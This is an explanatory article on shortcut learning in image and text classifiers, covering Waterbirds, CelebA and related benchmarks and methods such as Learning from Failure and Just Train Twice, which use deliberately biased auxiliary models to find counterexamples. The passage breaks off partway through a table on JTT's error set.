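# Using deliberately biased models to find examples that follow or break a shortcut

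## Shortcuts, counterexamples and missing labels

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not part of the intended task. Photographs of ducks and gulls usually contain water, so a classifier can learn to answer "waterbird" whenever water is in the picture. It will do well on most photographs but fail on a duck standing in a wood. Someone normally has to know about the shortcut and label photographs for it by hand to find these counterexamples. In one family of methods, researchers try to avoid that work by training a model that is likely to rely on the shortcut and treating its mistakes as likely counterexamples.

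The same problem goes by several names, including spurious correlation, dataset bias, confounder and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reacting to the questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) tries to organize these terms. It calls a correlation between the label and a feature spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Most papers use "shortcut" more loosely to mean the feature itself, which makes it easier to discuss which examples follow the shortcut.

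Some of these correlations exist in the world (waterbirds spend their time near water), and others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. Whether either kind is spurious depends on the task. If the goal were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that humans define tasks, and that the data alone does not determine which feature matters.

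*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the shortcut classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule does not. Plainer names are shortcut-aligned, for examples that follow the shortcut, and shortcut-conflicting, for counterexamples to it.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of forest or open water. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The label is the type of bird, and the shortcut is the background. A group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four groups.

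| Group | Training images | Share of the data | Relation to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | aligned |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | conflicting |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | conflicting |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | aligned |

A rule that ignores the bird and reads off the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Standard training gives a model little reason to do better than this on the remaining 240. It minimises the average loss over all *n* training examples, a procedure known as empirical risk minimization (ERM):

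$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on input *x* with label *y*. The 56 waterbirds on land are only about one in 86 of the examples in this average, so a model can fail on all of them and raise the average loss only slightly.

Average accuracy hides such a failure for the same reason. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains for this directly, by minimising the average loss of the group that currently has the highest one:

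$$\min_{\theta}\;\max\{L_1(\theta),\dots,L_m(\theta)\}$$

Each *L* in this formula is the average loss over the training examples of one group, and *m* is the number of groups (four in Waterbirds). When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both procedures on Waterbirds, standard training reached 97.0% average accuracy but 63.7% on the worst group. Group DRO had a lower average accuracy, 93.5%, but reached 91.4% on the worst group.

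These baselines vary widely between papers. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for standard training on Waterbirds, while *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 85.5%. An improvement over standard training is therefore meaningful only within one set of experiments. Group DRO usually serves as the upper reference because it has information that the other methods lack, but it is not a strict upper limit. Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% by discarding data until all four groups were the same size and 87.1% with group DRO, though this difference is within the spread between their runs.

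### Why the group labels are usually missing

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which need group labels. Waterbirds has these labels because its makers chose the background of each image, but ordinary datasets seldom have them.

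Shortcut labels are missing partly because they can be expensive to collect. A classifier of toxic online comments may rely on mentions of particular demographic groups. Liu and colleagues point out that to label that shortcut, annotators would have to read every comment and mark all the identities it mentions.

A more basic problem is that someone must already know what the shortcut is, so a larger annotation budget doesn't help with a shortcut nobody has thought of. Nam and colleagues note that annotators need a clear understanding of the shortcut, and that finding one can take a research project. They cite work on image classifiers that relied on texture where people would look at shape. The researchers discovered this by synthesising images with altered textures and testing classifiers on them.

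"Without group labels" often means only that the training set has none. Liu and colleagues still use a small validation set with group labels to choose their settings, and Idrissi and colleagues found that group information matters most at this stage. Such methods avoid most of the annotation, but someone still has to identify the shortcut in order to label the validation set.

### Reading a model's errors

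Suppose a classifier learned to classify Waterbirds images using only the background. It would label every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird. Its mistakes on the training set would be the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. These are all the counterexamples in the training set, and nobody would need to label the backgrounds to find them.

The methods try to approximate this. They first train a biased auxiliary model, whose only job is to rely on the shortcut and so to score or flag examples. The examples it misclassifies form the error set. The main model, the one that people actually want to use, then trains with the help of those scores. Everything depends on making the auxiliary model learn the shortcut and little besides. Nam and colleagues found that networks fit the shortcut-aligned examples first when the shortcut is the easier feature to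 learn, and several of the methods lean on that. There are four ways of going about it:

- Less capacity. A small network or a simple classifier may be able to represent the shortcut but not the intended feature.
- Less training. A network stopped after a few passes through the data may have fitted the shortcut and not yet the exceptions.
- A loss that favours easy examples. Examples that the model already gets right have more influence on its next update, which strengthens whatever pattern it picked up early.
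- Less of the input. A partial-input model sees only part of each example, such as the question without the image, so it can learn only what that part gives away.

The flags are most commonly used to reweight training, so that flagged examples appear more often and the main model can no longer reach a low loss through the shortcut alone. Dataset builders can instead remove the examples that the auxiliary model gets right, because a shortcut may solve them. A third use is to audit a benchmark. If a model can answer many of the questions in a visual test without being given the images, a high score on that test is weak evidence of visual ability.

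### The other recurring datasets

Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are artificial, like Waterbirds, and let the experimenter set the number of counterexamples. Colored MNIST has 60,000 handwritten training digits. In the version by Nam and colleagues, each of the ten digits is paired with its own colour, and between 95% and 99.5% of the training images follow the pairing. The rest take one of the other nine colours. At 99.5%, about 300 training images are counterexamples. Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same design to 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The shortcut is the type of image damage, such as fog, frost or pixelation, paired with each kind of object.

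CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the usual task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. The shortcut is gender as the dataset records it. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. The 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 of women who are not blond, 66,874 of men who are not blond, 22,880 of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men.

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, so 76.1% of the training pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" are contradictions. Pairs without such a word split almost evenly between the three labels, so the shortcut is of little use in predicting their labels. This makes the division into aligned and conflicting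 examples less clear than in Waterbirds, and Liu and colleagues leave MultiNLI out of the analyses that depend on it. The smallest of the dataset's six groups, pairs whose second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

### Measuring an error set

Recall, precision and enrichment measure the quality of a list of suspected counterexamples. Recall is the share of all actual counterexamples that the method flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are actual counterexamples. Enrichment is precision divided by the share of actual counterexamples in the whole dataset, which measures the improvement over flagging at random.

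For example, a dataset might have 1,000 examples, of which 50 conflict with the shortcut. If the auxiliary model errs on 45 of those 50 and on 30 of the 950 aligned examples, its error set has 75 members. The error set's recall for conflicting examples is 90% (45/50), and its precision is 60% (45/75). Conflicting examples make up 5% of the dataset, so they are 12 times as common in the error set (60/5). A perfect list would have an enrichment of 20 times.

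Precision is sensitive to errors on aligned examples because there are so many of them. Here the model misclassifies only about 3% of them, yet those errors make up two fifths of the list. If it misclassified 150 of them (about 16%), recall would stay at 90% but precision would drop to 23%.

Published results can look worse than the toy case and still be useful. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, flags Waterbirds images slightly differently, by blurring each one and checking whether a fully trained model changes its prediction. Of the 462 images flagged, 169 belong to the two conflicting groups, which gives a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%, or an enrichment of about 7. Although nearly two thirds of the flags are wrong, rebalancing the training data with them raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.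 The result comes from one dataset and a single run, but it fits the idea that a false alarm does little harm when it only adds some weight to an ordinary example. False alarms may matter more when the flags are used to remove items or audit a benchmark.

All three numbers require group labels, so researchers can compute them on a benchmark like Waterbirds but can't check whether they hold for a dataset whose shortcut nobody has labelled.

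An example's score also depends on whether the auxiliary model trained on that example. The score is in-sample if it did and held-out if it did not. The two can differ greatly because large networks can memorise their training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it converged. Its training accuracy was 100% on every group, including waterbirds on land, but its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 60.0%. The model's in-sample error set is therefore empty, even though the model does poorly on unseen counterexamples.

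One way around this is to stop training early and still score the training examples. After a single pass through the data, the same kind of network was right on only 7.1% of its worst training group. The alternative is to train on one part of the data and score another. If accuracy on unseen training images is similar to accuracy on the test images, even the fully trained network would misclassify about 40% of its worst group, and so flag those images. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) analyse in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, takes this second approach. It gives each held-out example a weight that shrinks exponentially as the model's probability for the correct label rises, and then retrains the network's last layer with those weights. Hill and colleagues attribute its gains mainly to the weights balancing the groups better.

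### Minority, hard and shortcut-conflicting examples

In Waterbirds, the conflicting groups are also the smallest groups and the ones on which standard training does worst. Researchers have tended to use "minority", "hard" and "conflicting" interchangeably, but a minority group has few examples, a hard group is one on which a particular model performs poorly, and a conflicting group is one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

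In CelebA, a group can go against the shortcut and still be large and easy to classify. Liu and colleagues list women who are not blond as a minority group because they go against the link between women and blond hair, but these women are the largest group in the dataset. Standard training classifies 95.1% of them correctly, and their share of the error set is about one hundredth of their share of the data. Hill and colleagues define minorities by size within each label, so they mark men who are not blond as the minority instead.

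Blond women, by contrast, are over-represented in the error set by a factor of 5.42, even though Liu and colleagues count them as following the shortcut. The suggested explanation is that blond hair is a rare label, found in only 15% of the images. Counting blond women as following the shortcut is also questionable. A model given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it predicted "not blond" for women as well as men, since three quarters of the women are not blond, and blond women would then be counterexamples too.

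## Learning from Failure: training one network to rely on the shortcut

Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks at the same time. The biased network learns to rely on the shortcut, and the main network trains with extra weight on the examples the biased one gets wrong. Nam and colleagues assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, based on two observations about how networks train on biased data.

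### Harmful and harmless shortcuts

Nam and colleagues first observed that some shortcuts do no damage. Using Colored MNIST with 99% of the images aligned, they trained one network to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. The correlation is equally strong in both tasks. They tested both networks on images in which every digit appears equally often in every colour, so the shortcut doesn't help. They repeated the experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10, with objects and types of image damage in place of digits and colours.

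| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy after training on biased data | Accuracy after training on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Name the object | Type of damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Name the type of damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The digit classifier lost almost half its accuracy, while the colour classifier lost practically none. Nam and colleagues call a shortcut malignant if it hurts accuracy in this way and benign if it doesn't. They attribute the difference to networks using whichever feature is easier to learn, so a correlation does harm only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature.

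Learning from Failure infers this from the drop in accuracy, since it has no separate measure of how easy a feature is to learn. The experiment closest to a direct test made the image damage more severe in four steps, and accuracy on objects after standard training fell from 35.37% to 22.72%. But severe damage is easier to recognise and also hides the object, so both features changed at once. Varying the noise in the digit colours is a cleaner test, and accuracy stayed between 49.66% and 50.97%. Perhaps colour was still much easier to learn than shape at every noise level tested.

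The second observation is that a network learns aligned examples before conflicting ones when the shortcut is harmful. The loss on aligned examples quickly dropped towards zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and fell only once the aligned loss was close to zero. With the roles reversed, so that the shortcut was harmless, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. A high loss early in training is therefore a sign of a counterexample when the shortcut is harmful, but a poor sign of one when it is harmless.

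### Why the shortcut comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that this pattern must appear in a simplified network. In their two-class setting, the label *y* and the shortcut feature *a* each take the value +1 or −1. An example is aligned if *a* = *y*, and α is the share of aligned examples. β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> measure how strongly the network responds to the shortcut and to the intended, or "core", feature, respectively.

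The margin of an example is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Averaged over random starting weights, it begins at zero. Its initial rate of growth is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta_c+\beta_s(2\alpha-1)\right]\ \text{for aligned examples},\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta_c-\beta_s(2\alpha-1)\right]\ \text{for conflicting ones.}$$

The factor 2α − 1 comes from examples cancelling each other out. Every example pushes the network to use the core feature in the same, correct direction. With the shortcut, aligned examples push one way and conflicting ones push the other, which leaves a net push of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. Conflicting examples start to go wrong when the shortcut's net push is larger than that of the core feature:

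$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

Suppose the shortcut has strength 1 and the core feature 0.5. If 95% of the examples are aligned, the left side is 0.9 and the condition holds. At the start of training, the margin of aligned examples then grows at a rate of 0.70, while that of conflicting examples falls at a rate of 0.20. If only 70% are aligned, the left side is 0.4 and the condition fails. Both margins then grow at the start, at a rate of 0.45 for aligned examples and 0.05 for conflicting ones. The threshold between the two cases is 75% aligned.

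Both kinds of example start with a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a fifty-fifty guess. When the condition holds, the loss on aligned examples falls below this value and the loss on conflicting examples rises above it for an initial period. The condition also explains why some shortcuts are harmless. Since 2α − 1 is at most 1, a shortcut no stronger than the core feature cannot satisfy the condition, however lopsided the data is.

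The proof relies on strong assumptions. The network is infinitely wide, which makes its training dynamics mathematically tractable, and it learns in continuous time instead of discrete steps. It has two parts that share no parameters, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each feature has the same strength in every example. The theorem also covers only an initial period of unspecified length, so it does not establish when the conflicting examples recover. An approximate calculation of the initial acceleration suggests that their decline slows from the start if the shortcut is strong enough, which fits the later turn in the loss curves.

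Fazla and Hashemi relax two of the assumptions. If feature strengths differ between examples, the condition for the loss to rise is different for each conflicting example. The loss on an example with a faint shortcut or an unusually clear core feature can fall from the start, and a method that selects examples with high early losses would then tend to miss it. If there are several shortcuts, an example's loss rises only when the shortcuts it breaks outweigh the core feature and the shortcuts it follows combined. An example can therefore break one shortcut and still look easy because it follows another.

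They also checked the order of learning in an ordinary network by training a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on Waterbirds. During training, they recorded its outputs for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. The test covers only one group in one dataset, but the network has none of the special structure that the theorem requires.

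### Training the two networks

The difference in early losses disappears if an ordinary network trains for long enough to fit the exceptions as well. Nam and colleagues try to preserve it by making the biased network concentrate on what it already finds easy. Both networks start from scratch or from the same kind of pretrained weights, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
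2. Update the biased network with a loss that favours examples it already classifies correctly.
3. Compare the two networks' losses on each example to get a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Update the main network on the same batch, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

The loss in the second step is generalized cross entropy, which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu introduced for training on data with wrong labels. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, ordinary cross entropy is −log *p*, while the generalized version is

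$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As *q* approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross entropy. For larger *q*, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by *p*<sup>*q*</sup>. Nam and colleagues use *q* = 0.7 throughout, as in the original work. With this value, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, and one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 20%.

A hard example can still have more influence than an easy one. With ordinary cross entropy, the pull on the correct label's output is 1 − *p*, so the hard example in this comparison pulls nine times as strongly as the easy one (0.9 against 0.1). The extra factor cuts this to about twice as strongly. At *p* = 0.01, the hard example's pull falls to about 0.04, less than half that of the easy one at *p* = 0.9. An example that the biased network gets confidently wrong therefore has little chance of correcting it.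 When the shortcut is harmful, the network's predictions on conflicting examples get worse early in training, so the effect reinforces itself.

The weight in the third step is the biased network's share of the two losses:

$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_D}$$

CE<sub>B</sub> is the biased network's ordinary cross entropy on the example, and CE<sub>D</sub> is the main network's, with D standing for "debiased". At the start of training, the two are about equal and every example has a weight near 0.5. Suppose that a little later, the biased network assigns probability 0.95 to the correct label of an aligned example, and the main network assigns 0.70. The losses are 0.05 and 0.36, so the weight is 0.13. For a conflicting example, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.40. The losses are 3.00 and 0.92, so the weight is 0.77.

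The conflicting example counts about six times as much, but in a dataset with 99% aligned examples, the aligned ones would still have about 16 times the total weight of the others. If the biased network gave the correct label of each aligned example a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the weight of each would drop to about 0.003, and the conflicting examples would outweigh them in total by nearly three to one. The method therefore works best when the biased network gives the correct labels of aligned examples a probability very close to 1 and is still badly wrong on the rest.

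Each example's weight changes throughout training. Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each example's losses to reduce fluctuations. Learning from Failure doesn't use a threshold to flag examples or create a separate error set.

### Results on images

On Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure beat standard training at every level of bias Nam and colleagues tried. The test sets are again balanced, and random guessing would score 10%. Of the methods compared, only group DRO uses shortcut labels.

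| Dataset | Aligned share | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |

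The gains are large but partial. With 99% of the images aligned, the method recovers about half of the accuracy the digit classifier lost to the shortcut, and about a third of what the object classifier lost.

On CelebA, average accuracy over the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 70.25% to 84.24%, close to group DRO's 85.43%. On the conflicting combinations, accuracy rose from 52.52% to 81.24%. When the task was to detect heavy makeup, with gender again as the shortcut, accuracy on the conflicting combinations rose less, from 33.75% to 45.48%, while group DRO reached 50.24%. These figures are averages over groups, but Liu and colleagues later found that the method's worst-group accuracy falls sharply when its settings are chosen without group-labelled data.

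Nam and colleagues also built a dataset of real photographs, Biased Action Recognition (BAR). It covers six actions, each with a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater or pole vaulting against the sky. Crowd workers sorted the photographs by setting. The 1,941 in the typical setting became the training set, and the other 654 became the test set. Test accuracy was 51.85% with standard training and 62.98% with Learning from Failure.

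ReBias, the comparison method, reached 59.74%. It also uses a biased network, but creates the bias by restricting what the network can represent, for instance to small patches of an image. As Mucsányi and colleagues explain, it then trains the main network to have internal features statistically independent of the biased network's. Choosing the restriction requires some idea of what kind of shortcut to expect. Learning from Failure instead assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature.

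The gain on BAR is hard to interpret because the training set is meant to contain no counterexamples. Nam and colleagues attribute it to extra weight on relatively hard training images, which may be photographs where the setting is less obvious, but they don't test this. The baseline also varies a lot. In a later study with different training settings, standard training alone scored 63.15% on BAR, slightly more than Learning from Failure had in the original experiment.

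### What the biased network contributes

In the most informative ablation, Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross entropy and kept everything else the same. The gain over standard training disappeared on Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, where accuracy was 49.90%, compared with 74.01% for the full method and 50.34% for standard training. A little of the gain remained on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 25.15%, compared with 41.37% for the full method and 22.72% for standard training.

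In the training curves, a normally trained network reached 100% accuracy on aligned examples but also got about half of the conflicting ones right, whereas the network trained with generalized cross entropy stayed near random guessing on the conflicting examples. As an auxiliary network learns the conflicting examples, its losses on them fall and they lose their extra weight.

How the main network uses the biased one also matters. In another test, Nam and colleagues kept the biased network but replaced the weights with a rule from RUBi, a method for visual question answering that uses the biased model's predictions to mask those of the main one. With 99.5% aligned images, the main network reached 36.42% accuracy on Colored MNIST, barely above the 35.34% from standard training. From this test of one rule on one dataset, they drew the broad conclusion that reweighting or resampling examples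 generally works better than altering predictions.

Later work applies the method beyond images. *EMO-Debias* (2025) benchmarks ways to reduce gender bias in speech emotion recognition, including Learning from Failure. It adapts generalized cross entropy to recordings with several emotion labels at once.

### Resampling by disagreement

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) keeps the biased network but trains it before the main network and uses it to decide how often the main network sees each example. The method, disagreement probability based resampling (DPR), derives its sampling weights from the goal of minimising the average loss on aligned or conflicting examples, whichever is higher. This resembles group DRO with two groups instead of four.

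As long as the conflicting examples have the higher loss, the goal amounts to minimising the average loss on them alone. Without labels nobody knows which examples these are, so Han and colleagues substitute the probability that the biased network disagrees with the label. The chance of drawing example *i* is

$$r_i=\frac{1-p_B(y_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_j\left(1-p_B(y_j\mid x_j)\right)}$$

where *p<sub>B</sub>* is the biased network's probability for the correct label. With the probabilities used earlier, 0.95 for an aligned example and 0.05 for a conflicting one, the conflicting example is 19 times as likely to come up. In a dataset with 99% aligned examples, about one draw in six would then be a counterexample.

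The derivation holds only while the main network does worse on conflicting examples than on those that follow the shortcut. Randomly initialised and pretrained networks had about the same loss on both, so Han and colleagues start the main network as a copy of the biased one, which makes this true at first. The condition may stop holding as the main network improves, but the sampling probabilities never change. Han and colleagues also alter the images at random, for example by changing colour or rotation, because repeating a few conflicting examples adds little variety.

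Starting from the biased network was essential on a version of Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images. No variant without this step got above 66.47%, while adding it alone gave 89.06% and the full method reached 97.52%. The 89.06% result used an auxiliary network trained with ordinary cross entropy. Such a network had brought no gain in the Colored MNIST ablation of Learning from Failure, so it can evidently help in some set-ups but not others, although the two experiments differ in architecture as well as method.

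The results on other datasets are more mixed:

- On a set of faces where the task is to judge age and gender is the shortcut, accuracy on conflicting images rose from 55.93% with standard training to 76.80%. The next best method reached 70.60%.
- On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 88.9%, but two earlier methods had already reached 88.8%.
- On a dataset of toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.6% to 70.9%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 82.9%. A rival method got 70.6% on the worst group with no loss of average accuracy.
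- On BAR, the score was 66.11% against 63.15% for standard training, a difference smaller than the spread between DPR's own runs.

Han and colleagues did not include Learning from Failure in the comparison, and their figures can't be compared with the original ones because their standard training already scored 60.94% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, versus 35.34% for Nam and colleagues. Han and colleagues name the dependence on the biased network as the method's main limitation. If that network captures the shortcut poorly, the sampling probabilities will be wrong too.

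### Scoring the shortcut and the core feature separately

A single loss can't show why an example is difficult. A common bird on an unusual background and a rare bird on its usual background may both have a high loss, though only the first breaks the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi therefore score the difficulty of each example's shortcut and core feature separately.

They train a biased network first, for a tenth of the usual number of passes through the data. After each pass they set an example's weight to

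$$\lambda_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\operatorname{median}(\ell)}\right)$$

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is its current loss. An example with almost no loss has a weight close to 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with four times the median has about 0.02. The purpose is the same as that of generalized cross entropy, but there is no *q* to choose and the weights adjust to the general level of the losses.

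They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second one's outputs. If the frozen network gives the correct label of an aligned example a probability of 0.95, the sum already favours that label and the second network has little left to learn from the example. On a conflicting example, the sum favours the wrong label, and the second network has to outweigh that preference using something other than the shortcut. An example's shortcut score is its average loss under the first network during training, and its core score is its average loss under the second.

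Waterbirds images can be split into bird and background, so the scores can be checked against each. The shortcut scores had a cosine similarity of 0.823 with scores from a network trained only on backgrounds (1 would mean that they are proportional), compared with 0.769 for scores from a biased network trained with generalized cross entropy at *q* = 0.7. A larger *q* did not help. The shortcut scores were also less similar to scores from a network trained only on birds (0.568, compared with 0.637), so they separate background from bird better, but still clearly incompletely.

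Fazla and Hashemi use the two scores to select a small training set. They split the examples into two clusters by their loss under the biased network and draw first from the high-loss cluster, which should contain the counterexamples. They fill the remaining places from the other cluster, taking examples from across the whole range of core difficulty if the selection is small and preferring those with easy core features if it is larger. They then train an ordinary network on the selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the selection is 10% of the data. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with the indoor or outdoor setting as the shortcut. UrbanCars-B contains images of city and country cars, with the background as the shortcut.

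| Dataset | Standard training, classes balanced | All data, true groups balanced | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.15% | 89.98% | 91.91% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.61% | 81.46% | 83.37% |
| MetaShift | 73.15% | 75.69% | 79.40% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.00% | 74.53% | 84.27% |

The selection did better than balancing the full dataset with true group labels in all four cases, though some margins are within the variation between runs. It also lowered average accuracy, from 97.97% to 92.83% on Waterbirds. The smaller training set doesn't shorten the final training, because the network makes ten times as many passes through it.

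Much of the benefit probably comes from changing the balance between groups. Waterbirds has only 240 conflicting images, so they can make up half of a selection of about 480. When Fazla and Hashemi selected 80% of the data instead, worst-group accuracy was 83.71%, not far above that of standard training.

They also replaced the first clustering step with the true group labels to measure how much its errors lowered accuracy. On Waterbirds this made almost no difference (92.06% instead of 91.91%). On Colored MNIST the labels raised worst-group accuracy from 83.37% to 88.26%, and on MetaShift, with a 20% selection, from 76.85% to 85.42%. The biased network's losses were thus nearly as useful as the labels on Waterbirds but noticeably less useful on the other two datasets.

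Fazla and Hashemi did not tune on group-labelled data, which would be an advantage over Learning from Failure. But they took their training settings from earlier work on the same benchmarks, and they turned off part of the selection procedure for Colored MNIST because its digits vary too little in difficulty. Someone working with a new dataset and an unknown shortcut would have to make such choices without knowing which ones suit the data.

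## Just Train Twice: using the mistakes of a model stopped early

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network, stops before it has fitted most of the counterexamples, and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network that sees the listed examples many times. Unlike Learning from Failure, JTT needs no special loss to keep the first network from learning the counterexamples, and it trains the two networks one after the other. Because the list of errors is fixed, Liu and colleagues, who developed JTT, could compare it with the true groups, and they found that it contained many examples that follow the shortcut.

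### Training twice

The procedure has two settings of its own, the length of the first training run, *T*, and the number of repetitions, λ:

1. Train a network in the standard way for *T* epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. They form the error set *E*.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in *E* λ times and every other example once.
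4. Train a new network on this set in the standard way.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

where the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is λ for the examples in *E* and 1 for all others. With λ = 1 this is standard training. If *T* is too large, the first network memorises the training set, the error set is empty, and the result is again standard training.

Liu and colleagues chose *T* = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, and *T* = 1 and λ = 50 for the much larger CelebA. Sixty epochs is early compared with the 300 for which they let the second Waterbirds network train. They also used a very small learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights, both of which slow memorisation. These settings probably contribute as much to the first network's bias as the early stop does.

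### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as "Muslim" or "female". The dataset has 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of the two labels and eight identities. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with all settings chosen on a validation set that has group labels.

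| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO on average, but the share ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. It also lowers average accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

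Idrissi and colleagues later reran the comparison and gave every method the same tuning budget of 50 random combinations of settings. They added a simpler baseline that samples each class equally often and uses no error set.

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Classes balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
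| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

JTT's advantage over standard training disappears here except on CivilComments, where balancing the classes works just as well. Much of the difference from the original results comes from a stronger baseline, as standard training on CelebA rose from 47.2% to 79.7%. However, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) again finds a large advantage for JTT on Waterbirds, with 83.1% against 62.6% for standard training and 62.8% with balanced classes. It is therefore unsettled how much JTT improves on a well-tuned ordinary network. The contents of the error set help explain why class balancing comes so close to JTT.

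### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues report that the error set has high recall for the worst group, the group on which standard training has the lowest accuracy. It contains 87.5% of this group on Waterbirds, 94.7% on CelebA, 67.1% on MultiNLI and 96.9% on CivilComments. Its precision is much lower, at 19.1%, 9.4%, 2.2% and 7.8% respectively.

In Waterbirds, the worst group is waterbirds on land. The recall of 87.5% means that the error set contains 49 of this group's 56 images. If those are 19.1% of the error set, the whole set has about 257 images. Each other group's share of the error set is its enrichment multiplied by its share of the training data. The last three columns below are approximate because they are calculated this way from the paper's tables.

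| Group | Enrichment | Share of training data | Share of error set | Images flagged | Share of group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | 1.2% | 19% | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | 3.8% | 27% | 69 | 37% |
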